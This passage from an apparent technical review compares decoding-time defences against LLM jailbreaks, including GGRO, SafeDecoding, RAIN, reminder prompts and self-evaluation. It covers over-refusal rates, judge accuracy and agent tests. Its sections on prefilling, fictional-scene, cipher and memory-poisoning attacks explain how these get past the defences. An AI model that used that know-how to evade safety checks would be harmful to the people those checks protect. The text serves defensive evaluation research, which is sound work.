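### GGRO: intervene where the model is uncertain

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (GGRO) also divides the text at points of high entropy. Instead of resampling until a segment is good enough, it uses the reward model to suggest a different first token:

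1. The base model writes a segment by greedy search, stopping when the entropy reaches a threshold.
2. The reward model scores the text and calculates a gradient, which estimates how the reward would change if another token stood at the start of the segment.
3. The system picks the most promising token, called a nudging token, and the base model rewrites the segment from there.
4. After up to eight versions, the system keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on.

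The minus sign in the printed formula for step 3 would favour tokens expected to lower the reward, but the explanation makes clear that the step is meant to favour tokens expected to raise it.

The threshold controls how often the system intervenes. In a test on 100 harmful requests with a prefilled "Sure, I can help with that.", 9.7% of the tokens were nudging tokens at a threshold of 1.5, and 26% of the attacks succeeded. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 increased nudging tokens to 16.2% but barely reduced the attack success rate, to 25%. Raising it to 2.0 cut nudging tokens to 6.3%, but 38% of the attacks succeeded.

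These shares greatly understate the work. With eight versions of each segment, the base model makes about eight passes for every token in the final answer. The reward model also runs forwards and, to obtain the gradient, backwards. The paper nevertheless describes the overhead as minimal. It does not time the plain base model, so its results give no time ratio, only a comparison with other search methods. These are the minutes for 100 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B:

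| Method | HH-RLHF dialogue | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 212 | 638 | 1,455 |
| Best-of-64 | 201 | 1,092 | 1,293 |
| CARDS | 92 | 286 | 528 |
| GGRO | 252 | 274 | 367 |

GGRO was the slowest of these on short dialogue answers and the fastest on the two sets of exam questions, where the model reasons at length before answering. The exam tests used a threshold of 2.0 instead of 1.5, which results in fewer segments and gradient calculations. The same increase weakened protection against prefilling attacks, so GGRO may not be as fast in safety settings as it was on exam questions.

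Memory use varied less than time. On the harmful requests, CARDS peaked at 29 GB and GGRO at 32 GB, mostly for the weights of the two 8-billion-parameter models. Best-of-64 peaked at 44 GB because it generated 16 answers at once.

### Costs on a busy server

The timings for ALIGNBEAM, CARDS and GGRO come from research code on single GPUs. A company that serves many users fills each batch with their requests, so each extra text takes the place of another user's request. Self-debiasing with six lead-ins might delay a single user on an idle GPU only slightly, but on a full server it would cut the number of answers by up to a factor of seven.

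Methods that rewrite segments are also hard to run in batches, because each answer stops and restarts at different points. For CARDS, Li and colleagues tried ending the segments of all answers in a batch together, based on their average entropy. Generating four answers at a time instead of one lowered the average reward from 12.2 to 9.7, and GPT-4's rating from 7.66 to 7.48 out of 10. They suggest iteration-level batching, in which the serving software can change the set of answers in a batch at every step, but warn that this could make memory use unstable.

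Speculative sampling, which many servers already use, complicates any correction because the system needs alignment scores for every drafted position, not just the next one. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) avoids this problem by using its safety expert to write the drafts. Wang and colleagues found that SSD took 0.92 times as long as the base model on Vicuna 7B, 0.89 times on Llama 2 7B and 0.71 times on Llama 2 13B, but the base model did not use speculative sampling. SSD might save no time on a server that already uses it, because the baseline there is faster.

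Closed models may not expose the logits that these methods need. If the interface returns the probabilities of a few top tokens, a developer might have to send a separate request for each token of the answer, and each request adds a network delay. If it returns none, the developer can still request several complete answers and use a reward model to choose one.

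## What the methods assume and how they fare in outside tests

Decoding-time correction depends on five conditions. The method must have access to logits, the alignment score must distinguish bad text from good, the prefix must indicate how the answer will continue, any second model must share the base model's vocabulary, and the attacker must not adapt to the defence. All six main methods use the base model's token probabilities, but they differ in which other conditions they require.

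| Method | What has to recognise harm | What it judges | Shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing | Base model after a lead-in | Next token | One model only |
| RAIN | Base model answering a question | Drafts of several blocks | One model only |
| ARGS | Reward model | Prefix plus one token | Avoidable, since a reward model can read plain text |
| SafeDecoding | Fine-tuned expert | First two tokens | Needed |
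| Alignment-Enhanced Decoding (AED) | Base model without the prompt | First 30 tokens | One model only |
| SDA | GPT-4.1, then the base model under an instruction | A complete first answer, then each token | One model only |

### Recognising bad text

RAIN's 7B judges were barely more accurate than chance, and methods that contrast two prompts depend just as much on what the base model knows. Dang and colleagues also ran ROSE, which subtracts the model's prediction under a harmful prompt, on Gemma 2 9B. It raised the share of attacks resisted from 30% to 51%, a gain about halfway between its large one on Llama 3.1 and its small one on Qwen2.5. The models differed most on encoded requests, none of which any of the three resisted without a defence. With ROSE, Llama resisted 51%, Gemma 25% and Qwen 8%. A harmful system prompt can only produce a contrast if the model recognises the encoded request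 as harmful.

A model that judges its own drafts may also favour them because they are its own. Language models tend to favour their own output when judging text, such as when they compare summaries, though this bias may be larger or smaller when they judge harm.

In RAIN, such a bias would do little damage if it raised every draft's score equally, because the search only compares drafts by the same model. It would do more damage if nearly every draft were rated harmless, since the search would then have little basis for choosing among them. With a filter that blocks answers below a fixed score, even an equal increase could let through answers that should be blocked.

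A separate problem arises when the judge and the generator fail on the same attacks. Suppose 100 attacks produce 40 harmful answers, and a judge misses a quarter of harmful texts at random. Ten harmful answers get through. If the judge is the same model that wrote the answers, and the attacks that made it write them also cause it to miss 30 of the 40, then 30 get through. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses pre-trained models to evaluate a generator's inputs and outputs, so the judge can be a different model from the one that wrote the answer.

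### Seeing where the answer is going

In theory, a reward model trained only on complete answers can give arbitrary scores to partial ones. SafeDecoding doesn't score partial answers, but it makes the related assumption that the first tokens determine whether the model complies. Shen and colleagues tested this assumption by fixing the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer before SafeDecoding could act. They also measured how SafeDecoding affected performance on school maths problems.

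| Model | Attack success, no correction | Attack success, SafeDecoding | Maths accuracy, no correction | Maths accuracy, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 67.3% | 67.3% | 21.5% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 46.1% | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% | 13.3% | 93.2% | 82.3% |

SafeDecoding gave no protection on Vicuna and almost none on Llama. On Qwen3 it raised the number of successful attacks from 9 to 44 out of 330. Qwen3 usually returns to a refusal on its own after a harmful opening, and the forced tokens may interrupt that. Shen and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but their results on Vicuna and Llama match those in the earlier Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding paper, where SafeDecoding also failed to stop such attacks.

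The loss of maths accuracy is surprising for a method meant to correct two tokens. The loss may occur because those tokens determine whether the model starts working through the problem or goes straight to an answer.

### Logits and a shared vocabulary

A developer can't always tell from a survey which methods need logits. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, lists AED and Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding as "black-box" methods. Both change the logits at every corrected token, so neither would work on a closed model that returns only text. The review notes elsewhere that decoding controls commonly require logits or compatible auxiliary models.

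ALIGNBEAM showed that a system can translate tokens between vocabularies, though it loses some of them. But an expert that shares the base model's vocabulary may still be unsuitable. Shen and colleagues kept SafeDecoding's formula on Vicuna and replaced its expert. With the original expert, trained on Vicuna's own refusals, none of the GCG attacks succeeded. With an expert fine-tuned on a different safety dataset, 46% succeeded, and with the small expert from their own method, 92% did. They conclude that their own method's gains come from its algorithm and not from the expert's training data. The result also supports SafeDecoding's warning that an expert trained on outside data may rank opening tokens too differently from the base model.

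### An attacker who adapts

Most tests of these methods use attacks designed against an undefended model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that such tests can establish a baseline, but that an attacker who knows the defence will probably optimise against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads).

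An attacker who knows the defence could keep the trigger signals of AED and Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding low, fool RAIN's judge, or elicit a refusal that turns into compliance after the two tokens that SafeDecoding adjusts. Brown and colleagues attacked their evaluator in various settings and report that it held up better than existing methods. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

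### Sixteen defences on the same model

In September 2026, Mia and colleagues compared 16 defences, including SafeDecoding and much simpler methods. They ran nine jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 50 harmful requests per attack, and measured false refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. The usefulness score averages an AI judge's ratings of relevance, quality and helpfulness.

| Defence | Attack success | False refusals | Usefulness | Total time | Time for final answer |
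|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 76.0% | 13.6 s | 4.3 s |
| SafeDecoding | 17.6% | 6.4% | 75.2% | 14.6 s | 5.4 s |
| Self-evaluation | 17.8% | 5.2% | 77.5% | 14.4 s | 5.2 s |
| Reminder prompt | 6.4% | 22.0% | 75.3% | 14.7 s | 3.8 s |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% | 74.6% | 15.5 s | 6.5 s |

The reminder prompt, Self-Reminder, only adds text that restates the model's safety instructions. It stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while SafeDecoding stopped about half. But Self-Reminder also refused 55 of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 16 for SafeDecoding and 20 for the undefended model.

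SafeDecoding's effect varied widely between attacks, which its average does not show. It reduced AutoDAN's success rate from 76% to 28% and a cipher attack's from 40% to zero. Against DeepInception, which uses fictional scenes, the success rate was 42% without a defence and 44% with SafeDecoding. An answer to that attack can open as a story, so its first two tokens are a poor guide to what follows.

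The total times are a poor guide to how much each defence slows the model. In every row, a separate model spends about 8.6 seconds deciding whether to use a tool. The reminder prompt appears slower than SafeDecoding only because running the tools took 2.3 seconds in that test, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 seconds in the other four. Generating the final answer alone took 1.26 times as long with SafeDecoding as with no defence, and 1.51 times as long with SafeProbing. The SafeDecoding paper reports ratios of 1.03 to 1.07, but these are per token, so they are not directly comparable.

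"Self-evaluation" in this comparison is probably applied to finished answers. If so, the 17.8% is not evidence about RAIN or AED. The names of the defences largely match those in *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that classes self-evaluation as processing after generation and cites Brown and colleagues for it.

If self-evaluation only filters finished answers, it can add refusals but not remove them. Yet there were fewer false refusals with self-evaluation (13 prompts) than without it (20). This seven-prompt difference must then come from random sampling or from the judge, so SafeDecoding's four-prompt improvement over no defence also means little.

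### A second comparison on an older model

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 attacks on Vicuna 7B, using 50 requests from HarmBench. With no defence, the average attack success rate was 61.2% and the false refusal rate was 5.2%. SafeDecoding lowered attack success to 31.3% but raised false refusals to 14.0%. The rates were 21.3% and 17.6% with the reminder prompt, and 12.9% and 29.2% with self-evaluation. As on Llama, the reminder prompt blocked more attacks than SafeDecoding and caused more false refusals, but the gap in refusals was much smaller.

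These results are also far above the 0–9% that SafeDecoding's developers reported on Vicuna. Against AutoDAN, SafeDecoding let through 66% of attacks in this test and none in Shen and colleagues' test. These two tests used different judges, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen-max, and may also have used different attack prompts.

Even the refusal rates can depend on the set-up. Prompt Guard, a classifier that screens the user's prompt, blocked every attack in both comparisons. Zhang and colleagues measured 5.2% false refusals with it, the same as with no defence, while Mia and colleagues measured 100%, which would make it useless. A different threshold or version could explain the difference.

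### What the comparisons imply for decoding-time correction

A developer who wants fewer successful attacks on Llama 3.1 could start with a reminder prompt. It needs no second model or access to logits, so it also works on closed models. SafeDecoding's extra work is justified only if it refuses fewer harmless requests, as it did in this test.

Whether the reminder's extra protection outweighs its extra refusals depends on how common attacks are. If 10 of 1,000 requests were attacks and the rest were harmless, then at the rates in the table the reminder would stop about one more attack than SafeDecoding and refuse about 154 more harmless requests. The gap in refusals would be smaller in real traffic, because XSTest consists of prompts that look suspicious. If half of the 1,000 requests were attacks, the reminder would prevent 56 more harmful answers but refuse 78 more harmless requests, and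 many developers would accept that.

The comparison tests each method at only one strength. If SafeDecoding's correction were strong enough that it too refused 22% of harmless prompts, it might block as many attacks as the reminder. A gentler reminder might refuse as few harmless prompts as SafeDecoding. Showing that either method is better overall would require results at several strengths.

SafeProbing, Zhao and colleagues' method of checking the draft at random steps, is better evidence for acting during decoding. On Llama it blocked slightly more attacks than the reminder, with as few false refusals as SafeDecoding. But it uses token probabilities to detect harm and then returns a fixed refusal, without correcting the probabilities. Its success therefore supports reading the model's predictions during generation more than changing them.

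Mia and colleagues also combine security, usefulness and speed into an overall score, on which the undefended Llama ranks second, just behind self-evaluation. The security part uses the plain harmful requests in XSTest, and the undefended model answered only 2.5% of them. It leaves out the nine jailbreaks, where the same model failed 34% of the time, so the ranking doesn't show that a defence is unnecessary.

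### How far to trust the judge of success

Attack success rates also depend on which evaluator judges the attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic evaluators with human labels on two sets of answers. One set has 400 answers, including refusals. The other has 330 answers, none of them refusals, and people judged 73 of these to be successful jailbreaks. Five evaluators used the same language model as their judge, so most differences among those five come from their procedures. The sixth, HarmBench, used its own trained classifier.

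The best evaluator was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer addresses each. It matched human judgments on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second at 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict, did much worse. Its accuracy on the second set was 85.5%, but people judged only 64.7% of the answers it labeled successful to be successful.

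Those percentages correspond to 55 correct detections, 30 false alarms and 18 misses. JailbreakBench would therefore report an attack success rate of 25.8%, compared with 22.1% based on human judgments. The evaluator misjudged 48 answers, but the two rates are close because the misses offset some of the false alarms.

When a defence works well, the judge's false positives outnumber the successful attacks it misses, so it overstates the attack success rate. On the set that includes refusals, JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes and detected about 90% of real successes (inferred from the other figures). If those rates applied elsewhere, JADES would report about 7.5% for a defence that lets through 2% of attacks and about 23% for one that lets through 20%, making a tenfold difference look threefold. Differences of a few points between strong defences, such as 5.1% and 6.4%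 in Mia and colleagues' comparison, may therefore reflect the judge's errors more than the quality of the defences.

Mu's study is also limited, because both sets are in English and each comes from a paper that also introduced one of the six evaluators. JADES's developers built one of the sets, but JADES did best on both, so it is less likely that it did best only because of that connection.

Mu did not test refusal-phrase matching but calls it a weak proxy, because an answer without a stock refusal can still contain nothing useful to an attacker. The opposite error, counting a harmful answer as safe because it contains a refusal phrase, is a bigger problem when evaluating SafeDecoding and AED, which can add refusal phrases without making the rest of the answer safe. The phrase counts in their original papers are therefore better evidence that the methods produce refusal wording than that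 they prevent harm.

A judge that reads the whole answer can still count a harmless answer as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers counted as successes for the DeepInception attack were often fictional stories or repetitions of the question, with no precise or harmful information. SafeDecoding's 60% failure rate against DeepInception in their test may therefore overstate the danger.

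### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its final answer, so methods that correct the first few tokens may correct the start of the reasoning and stop long before the answer begins.

Mia and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-4B suggest a more drastic effect. The model wrote an average of 1,020 reasoning tokens per prompt without a defence and 11 with SafeDecoding. Its usefulness score fell from 76.4% to 57.1% and false refusals rose from 2.4% to 15.6%, while the share of plain harmful requests it answered rose slightly, from 3.7% to 4.2%. An expert model trained on short refusals may have made Qwen3.5-4B skip the tokens that start its reasoning, but a software setting that turns reasoning off would have the same effect.

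This problem is hard to see in the overall score because faster responses score higher. SafeDecoding took 32 seconds per prompt, compared with 72 seconds for no defence, and the two tied for overall score. A defence can save time by removing the reasoning, just as it can by refusing to answer.

The reminder prompt did better on this model. It reduced harmful answers on plain requests to 1.0%, with 4.8% false refusals, and usefulness rose to 81.6%. Its published speed is less certain because its token counts match those for self-evaluation to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The nine jailbreaks were tested only on Llama, so these results do not show how well any of the defences would protect Qwen3.5 against them.

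### Agents and long tasks

An agent uses a language model to plan a task, store information and operate tools such as a web browser or an email account. Its most harmful output may be an action, even if the text contains no offensive phrase. Mia and colleagues tested three attacks on an agent built around Llama 3.1. One targeted its planning, one planted false information in its memory, and one used automatically evolved prompts. The table shows the effect of self-evaluation on the final answer and on the step before it.

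| Attack on | Harmful final answers | With self-evaluation | Unsafe plans or memories | With self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 11.5% | 0% | 91.5% of plans | 93.6% of plans |
| Memory | 17.3% | 0% | 93.2% of memories | 95.7% of memories |
| Model, through evolved prompts | 25.0% | 0% | 35.1% of plans | 26.1% of plans |

Self-evaluation removed every harmful final answer but left almost all the plans and memories unsafe under the first two attacks. Under the planning attack, 79% of the agent's task-related tool interactions were unsafe with self-evaluation, compared with 68% without it. Self-evaluation also raised the time per task from 122 to 503 seconds. The absence of harmful final answers is not conclusive, because the test appears to have been small. The published rates all fit a test of 52 tasks, and a true failure rate of 5% would produce no failures in 52 tasks about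 7% of the time.

The reminder prompt, which had worked well against ordinary jailbreaks, reduced the rate of harmful final answers from 17.3% to 5.8% under the memory attack but had no effect on it under the planning attack.

These agent tests did not include SafeDecoding or any other method that corrects token probabilities. Such a method could in principle correct a tool command, since the model also writes commands token by token. But a command to delete a folder consists of the same tokens whether the folder belongs to the user or to someone else, so an alignment score trained to recognise offensive phrases or refusals provides little basis for distinguishing the two cases. Shen and colleagues also say it is unclear how well their method works over long tasks.

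RAIN and CARE can roll back a harmful passage before the user sees it, but they cannot take back an email that an agent has already sent. An agent system that relies on them would have to hold each action until the check is complete, and the check would have to cover what the action does as well as its wording.
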